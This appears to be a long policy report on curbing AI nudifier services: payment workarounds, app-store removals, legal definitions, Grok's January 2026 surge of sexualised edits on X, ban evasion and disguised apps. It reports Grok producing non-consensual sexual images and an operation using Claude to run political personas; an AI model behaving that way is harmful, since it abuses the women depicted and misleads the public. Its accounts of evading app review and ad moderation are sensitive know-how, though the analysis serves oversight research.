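Payment looks like a better point of control because few companies run card networks. Civitai extended its ban on models of real people in May 2025, as it was losing the ability to accept card payments. But Civitai had a large legitimate business to protect, while a nudifier would have to give up its whole business to comply with such a demand.

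Nudifiers have instead found ways around the card companies. The institute's researchers found the names or software of Square, Stripe and PayPal on dozens of sites, though they did not check whether customers could pay that way. When they followed the payments on individual sites, the card payment button often led to a cryptocurrency service. The customer sees an ordinary Visa checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency, so the bank has trouble seeing what the customer bought. Lakatos and Mantzarlis describe an intermediary called Luxury Fintech that plays a similar role.

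Other sites, and most of the Telegram bots that make these pictures, take Telegram Stars, the app's own currency. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's or Google's app store, so the two companies process money that ends up paying for deepfakes their own rules prohibit. One site with over a million visitors a month promises recruits $1,000 to $5,000 a month to accept payments through their personal accounts on Venmo, Cash App and similar services.

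Each workaround costs the operator money. An intermediary takes a share, and some customers will give up when a site asks for cryptocurrency. Nobody appears to have measured how many give up, which would help show how much card companies could achieve by withdrawing service. Some operators can afford high costs. One site claims to have paid more than 2.6 million dollars in commissions, at rates of up to 40 per cent, to people who brought in customers. If that is true, those customers spent at least 6.5 million dollars.

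### Traffic after a year of enforcement

In 2025, MrDeepFakes closed, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, and Meta promised in June to crack down on advertisements for nudifiers. Traffic to the main nudifiers hardly changed. Ten of the leading sites that Indicator tracks together had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best-known, had 1.98 million visits on its main domain, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

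These counts have no comparison group. Image generators improved quickly that year, and traffic might have grown much more than 4 per cent without enforcement. The figures do rule out a large fall in traffic.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that by February 2026, 11 of the sites in the original suit had shut down, at least in California. Two defendants had settled, and Chiu expected to win by default against at least three others. One defendant had still not received the court papers. A default judgment may be hard to collect from a company abroad, but it could give a host or registrar a stronger reason to act than a complaint from the public.

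Advertising controls had even less visible effect. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025, at least 9,156 of them after 10 September, three months after Meta's promise. It later counted at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. These counts include only the advertisements its reporters found, and they do not measure how many people saw them. Some of the advertisements led to services that did not deliver the promised pictures, which suggests that some of the advertisers were scammers.

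Removing every advertisement would probably do little to the largest sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated where the ten most visited sites got their 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026:

| Source of visits | Share |
|---|---|
| Direct, by people who typed the address or saved it | 52.5% |
| Search engines | 25.0% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
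| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Indicator found that the advertisements mostly promoted smaller nudifier services, while the most popular ones relied on links from adult websites and on repeat customers. An advertising ban would therefore make it harder for new nudifiers to become known but would hardly affect established ones.

Search engines could do more. The institute's researchers found links to nudifiers on the first page of results on Google, Bing and Yahoo, often in articles listing the "best" ones. Six AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all refused to provide such a list when the researchers asked for one.

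### App stores in 2026

A nudifier has fewer alternatives to Apple's and Google's app stores than to most of its other suppliers, and an app removed from both loses most phone users who look for apps there. The company can still run a website that anyone can open in a phone's browser, but it loses the stores' help in finding users, taking payments and making the app look safe.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, tested Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. The group's *Broken Promises* reported the first results in January. Its *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, reported that each company had by then removed more than two dozen apps. Android Authority (2026) gives totals for the apps that the April searches still found, and IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* gives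 the removals that followed. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported the October results.

| Report | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue of the apps | Removals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 705 million | $117 million | More than two dozen by each company |
| April | 20 on Google, 18 on Apple | 483 million | $122 million | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple |
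| October | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 6 by Google, 25 by Apple (by 28 September) |

Pressure on the companies grew between the second and third tests. In May a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition. San Francisco's city attorney sent legal letters in July. Pal (2026) reports in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple then removed several more apps.

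The removals had some effect. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found many nudifiers in both stores by searching for the usual terms, but in June the same searches returned none. By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake".

The October test still found 135 apps because the group also searched for ordinary phrases such as "face swap", "AI photo editor" and "AI kiss". It downloaded the first 15 results for each of 14 terms and tested whether each app would undress a woman in an AI-made photograph or put her face on a naked body. The stores had blocked the words that developers used to describe nudifiers, but apps with the same abilities remained under other descriptions. In November, researchers reported a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like harmless tools and showed a deepfake menu only after installation,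 according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026).

The apps that Apple and Google removed from their stores also kept working on the group's test phones, where they were already installed. Apple has since required apps to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, and has strengthened its rule against hidden features. It made both changes on 16 October, three days after the group asked it for comment.

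### What the $3.9 billion includes

The January and October revenue totals cover different kinds of apps. The October total is 33 times larger, and nudifiers are unlikely to have grown that much in nine months. January's 102 listings earned an average of about $1.1 million each, and October's 135 apps about $29 million each. A search for "AI photo editor" will return popular general-purpose apps, and the October total includes everything those apps earned, whatever their customers used them for.

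The 3.9 billion dollar total means something very different if it includes Grok. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, names Grok among the apps behind the total, but it does not appear in the Tech Transparency Project's own list of key findings. If Grok is included, so are the subscriptions of people who use it only to write or search. Sherman, who works for the campaign group UltraViolet, also describes the 3.9 billion dollars as revenue of Apple and Google, but the Tech Transparency Project's figure is for the apps' revenue, of which the stores take a share.

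The count of 135 apps also depends on a broad definition. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the count includes apps that could add a bikini or lingerie to a picture, and that the group did not specify how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to the label for some of the editing apps. The test is good evidence that a 13-year-old's account could reach apps with these abilities, but weak evidence of how much money people spend on undressing women.

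### Deciding what counts as a nudifier

Apple's objection reflects a real difficulty. An app can undress someone in a photograph by inpainting, in which a model repaints a chosen part of the picture to fit the rest. Inpainting is also used to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph or show a shopper in a different coat. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, point out that each step in nudifying is harmless and common in legitimate software. A store that banned inpainting would have to ban most photo editors.

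A store can instead test which requests an app blocks. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which 70 per cent of 155 face-swap services produced nude pictures on request. The other 30 per cent had some safeguard, so a service can offer face swaps without producing nudes. But an app can pass review and change later, which Apple calls "bait-and-switch". A test may also produce an illegal picture, though a tester can avoid this for adults by using photographs of people who do not exist. Inpainting can restore a model's ability to draw nudity after its developers thought they had removed it, so testing each feature separately may miss what they do together.

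Lawmakers have defined the tools in different ways. Texas forbids AI systems intended solely to produce such material, which leaves an obvious defence for any app that also does something else. Minnesota's law, HF 1606, applies whatever the service's purpose. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service to let users nudify an identifiable person, to do it for them or to advertise such a service. This definition would cover an app that calls itself a photo editor, and could also cover a general-purpose chatbot whose filters fail.

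Minnesota exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". This protects traditional editing software, which skilled people can use to fake nudes. The boundary is less clear for free AI programs that users install and configure themselves. A supplier could argue that a program requires skill if it takes an afternoon to set up, though many people who buy ready-made nudifiers could follow the setup instructions.

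The law in England and Wales depends on intent. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images of people without their consent. Creating or requesting such an image has been a crime there since 6 February 2026. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions over these tools in England and Wales or the United States. They expect prosecutors to rely on evidence such as how an operator advertised the tool, because its ability to make nude pictures does not prove that the operator intended that use. Intent should be easy to prove against a site that promises to undress "any woman", and much harder against an app with a hidden menu.

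The Act also lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce illegal images, but this scheme is not yet running. Until it is, testers have no clear legal protection when they check whether an app can make child abuse imagery.

Operators have prepared for legal trouble by spreading their businesses across countries. The company behind one of the most visited nudifiers is registered in Belize and in England, including at a home address in Norwich, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied and found none that operated from a single country with transparent ownership. British police could visit the Norwich address, but the people who run the service may be elsewhere.

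Courts can reach the stores, hosts and payment companies more easily, and several have said they would rather act on a legal order than on their own judgment. Cloudflare said this before it dropped Kiwi Farms. British law does not yet make full use of this, because the Online Safety Act treats app stores as ancillary services and does not give them all the duties of social networks and search engines.

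## Restricting an image generator built into a social network

A nudifier rents or borrows most of what it needs from other companies, and any of them can refuse to serve it. Some users of X had publicly used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in images since at least May 2025, and this became a mass trend at the end of that year. Grok relied on far fewer outsiders than a nudifier does. Elon Musk's company xAI made the chatbot and owned the social network, so it controlled the model and much of the distribution.

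### Four steps in one public reply

Before Grok, according to Fontana and colleagues, an abuser had to take four steps to make and spread a sexual deepfake: find a capable tool, get a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private and publish it. Each step took effort, and the last gave a platform the chance to catch the upload.

On X, a user could make and publish a fake by replying to a woman's post. Her photograph was already there, so he only had to tag Grok and describe the change he wanted. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same conversation, without him having to decide separately to publish it. People who knew her were more likely to see the fake there than on a deepfake forum, though she was also more likely to find out about it than if he had shared it in a private group.

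The arrangement did make the generator easier to control in one respect, because Grok ran on the company's servers and xAI could change its behaviour for everyone at once. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model or adapter that people have already downloaded.

### The restrictions of January 2026

The restrictions came in quick succession, and governments imposed some of them.

| Date | Event |
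|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering photographs with Grok |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits picture requests to the Grok account to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 14 January | X announces a block on revealing edits of real people, and a geoblock |
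| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 January – 1 February | All three countries restore access |

The start date comes from Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Reports differ by a day on the date of the paywall, possibly because of time zones.

X announced two measures on 14 January, in a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The first stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including those who paid. The second stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only where such pictures are illegal.

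The paywall and the geoblock are distribution controls, because they determine who can use the tool and where. The block on revealing edits is a model-layer control, because Grok refuses the request itself. But X applied that block to only one channel, and the same generator could still make such pictures elsewhere.

The national blocks may have helped bring about the refusals. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove some tools. But Britain had opened an investigation two days before X's announcement and California opened one the same day, so nobody can tell which pressure mattered most.

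### Measuring the surge

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, took these totals from a company that collects posts on X. They had two AI models examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised pictures of women.

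The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images over 11 days. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Chance error is very small in a sample that large, so the definition of "sexualised" matters more. The group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its total therefore includes pictures of people who do not exist.

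The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and this range doesn't account for any mistakes in judging age.

Genevieve Oh, the researcher who had counted deepfake sites in Google results, examined one day of Grok's output in early January. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour on five leading deepfake sites. These made up 85 per cent of Grok's images, which implies about 190,000 images of all kinds that day. The count by Conger and colleagues averages almost 490,000 a day, so the two methods probably covered different parts of Grok's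 output.

Only AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, published figures from both before and after the restrictions began. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10 per cent by 13–14 January.

To measure how much abuse remained later, Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to collect recent conversations from Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March. Of about two million conversations, 51,477 contained an image by Grok, and the images could still be retrieved for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexual deepfake and received one. One person checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. The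 figure is 2.94 per cent without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

### Why the figures do not form one series

| Measured by | Period | Out of | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December – 1 January | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 or 9 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
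| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's images | Suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Not given | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Requested sexual deepfakes that Grok supplied | 2.94–3.05% |

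The rows of the table measure different things, so they do not show that abuse fell from 85 to 3 per cent in three months. If a user asked for a picture of an invented woman on a beach and Grok drew her in a bikini, most of the January studies would have counted the image. Fontana and colleagues would not have, because they required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. They also counted conversations, which can contain several images. Applying the January definitions to their data would probably give a higher share.

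The 3 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often Grok's refusals failed, because the study covered only conversations in which Grok made an image. If users made 3,000 abusive requests and Grok refused 1,474 without making an image, the study would find 1,526 cases. It would find the same number if users made 30,000 requests and Grok refused 28,474, even though the refusals would be far more effective.

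The share is somewhat uncertain because the pictures in 1,436 conversations had disappeared, and X or the users may have deleted them because they were abusive. If all of them were abusive, the share would be 5.8 per cent. The daily share stayed mostly in the low single digits over the five weeks, with one peak just above 6 per cent. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they do not claim that abuse rose or fell.

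### What the paywall did and what the refusals did

A paywall should reduce the number of people making images, while refusals should reduce the share of images that are abusive. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the paywall. They had no comparison group, and a craze that started with a celebrity's joke might have faded anyway, but one would expect a sharp drop when most users lose access.

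The fall in the share of minimal-attire images is harder to explain by the paywall alone. Suppose 53 of every 100 images showed people in minimal attire. If the paywall removed 80 per cent of the other images, it would have had to remove about 98 per cent of the minimal-attire ones to bring their share down to 10 per cent. That would mean the people who wanted such pictures were far less willing to pay than everyone else. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator whom users targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible already had paid subscriptions.

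The announced block can't easily explain the fall either, because AI Forensics took its second measurement on the day of the announcement and the day before. X may have tightened Grok's refusals before the announcement, which would fit AI Forensics' view that X had added some safeguards. None of the studies compares countries, so the effect of the geoblock is unknown.

In the days after the announcement, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, according to Conger and colleagues. Fontana and colleagues later found that three-quarters of the confirmed cases combined at least two kinds of change, such as to clothing and pose. Each change can look harmless alone, so a filter that searches for words about nudity will miss many of these cases. Fontana and colleagues recommend judging the whole conversation, including the original photograph,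 before Grok posts anything.

X could also have acted against the people making the requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3 per cent, or about 34 cases each. By then the Grok account made pictures only for paying users, so X should have had payment details for all of them. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, objected in Nolan's article that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. That makes abusers harder to identify, but X doesn't need a real name to close an account. Closing the nine accounts would have removed a fifth of the cases in the sample, though their owners could have bought new subscriptions.

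### The app and the website

X's restrictions of 14 January applied to Grok on X but not to the separate Grok app and website. AI Forensics reported that the app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures than Grok did on X, including full nudity. Apple and Google kept the app in their stores. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's own platform still hosted such material.

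This kind of displacement takes very little effort. Members of r/The_Donald had to register on a new site, but a Grok user whose request was refused on X could open another product from the same company. By 19 March, xAI had limited image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers, but anyone willing to pay could still use both.

The move may reduce harm even if the user makes the same picture. He has to supply the photograph himself and publish the result separately, which restores two of the four steps, and the fake no longer appears automatically under the woman's post. But if he sends it to her colleagues in a private chat, she may not know it exists. Researchers can sample public replies but not private sessions, so no one knows how many users moved or what they did with the pictures.

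### One company on both layers

When separate companies run the generator and the platform, either can act if the other does not. Here X would have had to restrict its own product while that product was attracting users. On 6 January X's head of product wrote that engagement over the previous four days had been the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. A host that drops a nudifier loses one customer, but xAI stood to lose traffic on its own network and, after the paywall, a reason for people to subscribe.

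X was also slow to remove what Grok had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. Others stayed available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

X also controlled much of the evidence. In late 2025, Fontana's team asked the company for data under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X refused, so the researchers collected public conversations in a way that they acknowledge probably broke X's rules.

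But joint ownership could make the company easier to sue. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Riana Pfefferkorn told Fortune that in this case the platform itself was generating the pictures at scale, and called the question of liability murky. St. Clair sued xAI in January, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued it in March.

### Regulators with partial powers

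Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Online Safety Act does not cover how the standalone Grok service generates pictures, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom can therefore pursue X over a fake that appears there, but not xAI for making the same fake in the standalone service.

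On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the question of children's access to pornography after X corrected a fault in its age checks. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom lists the case as open, with no provisional finding, and promises another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people shown had not consented.

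Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from X, or to make internet providers block it. Campaigners and companies have used the same measures against Kiwi Farms and nudifiers, but here a court would be ordering them against a major social network.

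Canada's privacy commissioner investigated X and xAI and concluded in June that both had broken federal privacy law. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) reports that the commissioner judged the current safeguards insufficient and recommended that X suspend the Grok function until it had better ones. The companies disputed the findings, though BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* says xAI accepted some of the recommendations. The commissioner cannot fine either company or force it to comply. Ofcom can impose penalties, but only on X.

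The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act may settle whether a platform can treat its own generator as separate from itself. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have covered all three Grok variants because each is either part of X or a system related to it, though X could claim that the chatbot is a different service. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X would have to assess the risks of the generator as well as the posts.

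The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules will help more than enforcing the ones that already applied to X.

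## Returning after a ban: operators who adapt

A ban achieves little if re-entry, the banned operator's return under a new account, name, app or domain, is easy enough. Most sellers of nudifiers can escape a regulator by reopening the next week under another name, as can people who run networks of fake accounts, but X and xAI cannot.

Most of the people in the ban studies had an audience or a community to lose. Alex Jones had followers he had gathered over years, and the members of r/The_Donald had a community. Someone who advertises a nudifier has neither. His customers want a picture and don't care who sells it, so he can quickly replace a banned account with a new one. An operator who spreads propaganda for a government may not need customers, because the government pays him whether or not anyone likes his posts.

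### What an account is worth to its operator

The number of accounts an operator has running is the number he opens each day multiplied by the days each one survives, the same formula that gives the number of pictures on view. In an invented example, an operator who opens 50 accounts a day, each lasting four days, has 200 live accounts. If better detection by the platform halves their survival to two days, he can still have 200 by opening 100 a day.

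Whether he bothers depends on money. If $v$ is what an account earns per day, $W$ the days it survives and $c$ the cost of replacing it, then each account is worth opening as long as

$$vW > c$$

An account that earns 3 dollars a day and is banned after four days brings in 12 dollars, so bans deter an operator only if a new account costs more than that. The table shows his daily profit if he always keeps 200 accounts running, which together earn 600 dollars a day.

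| Cost of a new account | Accounts survive four days | Accounts survive two days |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $500 profit | $400 profit |
| $7 | $250 profit | $100 loss |

If accounts cost 2 dollars each, doubling the speed of detection cuts the operator's revenue by a sixth and he carries on, but at 7 dollars each it puts him out of business. Faster detection and more expensive accounts therefore work best together, and a platform that invests only in detection may see no change until detection is fast enough to make the operation unprofitable.

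An operator who works for a state has a budget and doesn't need to make a profit. If he has 100 dollars a day and accounts cost 2 dollars each, he can open 50 a day, and if each lasts four days, he has 200 running. If accounts last only half as long, he has 100, unless his employer doubles the budget. Better detection therefore reduces his presence immediately, but he has no break-even point at which he would give up.

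The calculation assumes that a new account is as useful as an old one. This is roughly true for advertisers, who can buy an audience from the platform on the first day, but false for influencers, who start again without one.

### How banned users return and how moderators recognise them

The most detailed evidence on re-entry comes from Wikipedia, where anyone can open an account without giving personal details and every edit is public. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 18,707 groups of accounts, each of which Wikipedia's moderators had traced to a single person or organisation. In 8,551 of these groups, they found at least one account that had been opened after a ban. They found 32,661 such returns in total, an average of nearly four for each of those 8,551 groups.

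These figures do not measure the share of all banned users who come back, because the researchers began with people whom moderators had already caught using several accounts. They also counted a return only if Wikipedia banned the new account too, which leaves out people who returned and behaved well, and people who returned and misbehaved without being caught. The second group could be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's own statistics, which say that moderators identify only 10 per cent of people who evade bans there.

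Counting only the first return in each group, half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban, though a few people waited a year or more. The new account typically lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 for the old one. People made fewer edits in total with the new account, but more per day. If Wikipedia's figures applied to the operator in the example, he would have to open five times as many accounts to keep the same number running. The true ratio is probably lower, because people who returned and were never caught would raise the new accounts' average survival. Even among those who were caught, 31.8 per cent of the new accounts outlasted the old ones.

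Most people who returned after a ban were recognizable because they went back to what they had been doing. The overlap between the pages edited by their old and new accounts averaged 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of pages, compared with 0.0001 when the old account was paired with an unrelated banned one. The old and new accounts also had more words in common than the unrelated pairs did. People whose second account outlasted the first chose less similar usernames and swore less, but they returned to the same pages even more than the others did.

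Niverthi and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to recognise returners from their first three edits. It would rate a returner as more suspicious than an honest newcomer about 85 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because honest newcomers vastly outnumber returners. A model of this quality might catch 80 per cent of returners while wrongly flagging a quarter of everyone else. If 100 of every 10,000 new accounts belonged to returners, it would flag about 80 of them along with nearly 2,500 innocent people. Moderators could use it to decide which accounts to check first, but a platform could not reasonably let it ban people.

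The model does better when moderators already know that an account belongs to a user who has returned after a ban and want to find that user's banned account. It usually ranks the right one first among the candidates. Moderators can then punish a fifth offence differently from a first.

Nudifier advertisers, like Wikipedia vandals, have a goal they cannot completely disguise. They can change an advertisement's name, picture and wording, but it still has to lead to a nudifier.

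### CrushAI's advertisements on Meta

CrushAI was a group of nudifiers that could turn one photograph of a real person into a video of them undressing. It depended on advertising far more than the large nudifiers described earlier, whose customers mostly return on their own. 404 Media reported that 90 per cent of the traffic to one of its sites, Crushmate, came from Instagram advertisements. Losing access to Meta's platforms should therefore have hurt CrushAI badly.

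Meta removed the operator's advertisements, and the pages that bought them, when journalists pointed them out. The operator then set up more Facebook pages, with AI-generated profile pictures of ordinary-looking people, and bought advertisements for new web addresses that led to the same service. According to Indicator, the network placed thousands of advertisements this way in the year before June 2025.

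Meta announced in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) that it was suing Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong firm it held responsible for such ads, after the firm had repeatedly tried to get around its advertising review. Meta said other advertisers use innocent pictures that its nudity detector will not catch, or register new domains as soon as it blocks the old ones. It said it had built tools to recognise these ads even when they contain no nudity, and that it had broken up four networks of accounts since the start of 2025.

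The results a year later were mixed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted 11,336 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram between February and the start of September 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them, but the advertisements reached millions of people while they were running. When an advertisement is removed, the advertiser stops paying for it and loses only the account and the time it took to set up.

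More than half of the advertisements, at least 5,909, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. These operators adapted less than CrushAI did, since they had not even changed their names. Meta could have stopped these advertisements by checking new ones against a list it already had. This might not have worked for long, since blocked operators have a reason to register new domains, but they would at least have had to pay for them. Meta told Indicator that the findings were another case of criminals adapting to get around moderation, which is hard to reconcile with the repeat offenders in the sample.

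Some operators have spare accounts running before a ban, so they need no time to return. In an earlier check, Indicator found that while Meta was blocking advertisements for one nudifier, the nudifier's operator had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts.

### An operator with hundreds of disposable apps

The network of disguised apps that researchers exposed in November 2026 shows re-entry on a larger scale. 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that AI Forensics, the Paris non-profit that also studied Grok, traced 444 related apps through shared settings on their websites. On 11 September, 27 of them were on Google Play and 21 on Apple's App Store, so at most about one in nine was available that day. The rest were replacements the operator had not yet used, apps the stores had already removed, or apps that had never got into the stores.

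The apps offered pet portraits, language lessons or workout plans. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reports that each one contacted a server after installation, and the server's response determined whether the app showed those features or a menu of pornographic templates. People who came from an explicit advertisement on Facebook or Instagram seem to have been more likely to get the hidden menu, though the researchers did not work out every condition. A reviewer at Apple or Google who installed the app in the ordinary way would have seen only the harmless features. Apple told WIRED, which published the investigation, that the developers had replaced the approved content after review.

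The disguise helps the apps survive longer, and their number makes each one expendable. The 27 apps on Google Play together had over 350,000 downloads. One, DiffAI, had more than 100,000, which leaves an average of under 10,000 for each of the others. If one downloader in 50 spent 4 dollars, roughly the price of a pack of coins in one of the apps, each of the others would have brought in about 750 dollars on average, before the store's share and the cost of advertising, which may have taken most of it. Even so, Google's one-off fee of 25 dollars for a developer account is no obstacle.

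The advertising accounts seem to have been just as expendable. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 advertisements since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern, and Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network's domains. If the two counts cover roughly the same activity, each account ran an average of about seven advertisements. However, the first count depends on how the researchers matched advertising text, and the second is Meta's own figure.

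After WIRED shared its findings, Apple removed 19 apps, and Google had already removed most of those on its store. Meta blocked 209 apps from advertising. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as WIRED finished its reporting. At one point the operator was registering about 30 new app websites a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026), a summary of the investigation.

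Nobody has measured how these removals affected the number of pictures people made. When an app is removed from the store, the operator still loses its ratings and its place in search results, and some users will not find the operator's next app. The network depended little on ratings or search, however, because it brought in customers through advertisements.

### What AI makes cheaper

To replace a banned account, an operator used to have to invent a name and a history, find photographs that a reverse image search would not trace, and write posts that did not repeat the last account's. A language model and an image generator can now do all of this in seconds. CrushAI's pages with generated faces are a simple example.

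AI cannot produce a working phone number, a payment card in another person's name, a device the platform has not seen before, or an account that already has a history. An operator has to buy or rent these. One nudifier site, for example, offered to pay recruits for the use of their personal payment accounts.

Suppose the 2 dollars that a new account costs in the example is 1.50 dollars for someone's time and 50 cents for a phone number. If AI reduces the cost of time to 5 cents, the account costs 55 cents, and the operator's profit rises slightly. The phone number is now almost the whole cost, so making numbers more expensive matters far more than making personas harder to write. AI may also help accounts survive longer. Platforms find networks partly by looking for repeated text, and banned users who returned to Wikipedia were partly recognisable by their vocabulary, but a model can write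 each account's posts in a different style.

AI companies can see some of this in how people use their models. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The operation used Claude to write comments and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic banned the operation from its service. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones engaged in scams, hacking and propaganda. It said it mostly saw operators adding AI to methods they already used.

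When an AI company bans an operator, it cuts off his access to its model. The company can see the instructions behind a hundred personas that look unrelated on X, which makes its evidence unusually valuable to the platform. But its ban is no stronger than any other account ban. The operator can open another account, switch to a competitor, or run an open-weight model on his own machines, where no company sees what he is doing. The companies' reports cover the networks they found and cannot show how many moved somewhere with less monitoring.

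The larger fears are still forecasts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Science* of "swarms" of AI-run personas that would each keep their own identity and memory, work towards a common aim, and adjust to people's responses with little human direction. Their article is a policy argument and does not measure such a swarm at work. Parts of what they describe have already happened in the operation Anthropic found, where the software chose which posts to answer. It is unclear whether a swarm would change many people's opinions, and that operation had little visible success. However, a platform that waited for proof would not act until an operation had both succeeded and been detected.

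### Pursuing the operator

If accounts are easy to replace, a platform can try to act against the people or companies behind them. Meta, for example, sued the firm Joy Timeline to stop it advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, though this would not close the service. Within a week, Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) named two more companies, one in Hong Kong and one in mainland China, that appeared to have links to the same apps. An order against one company does not automatically bind the others.

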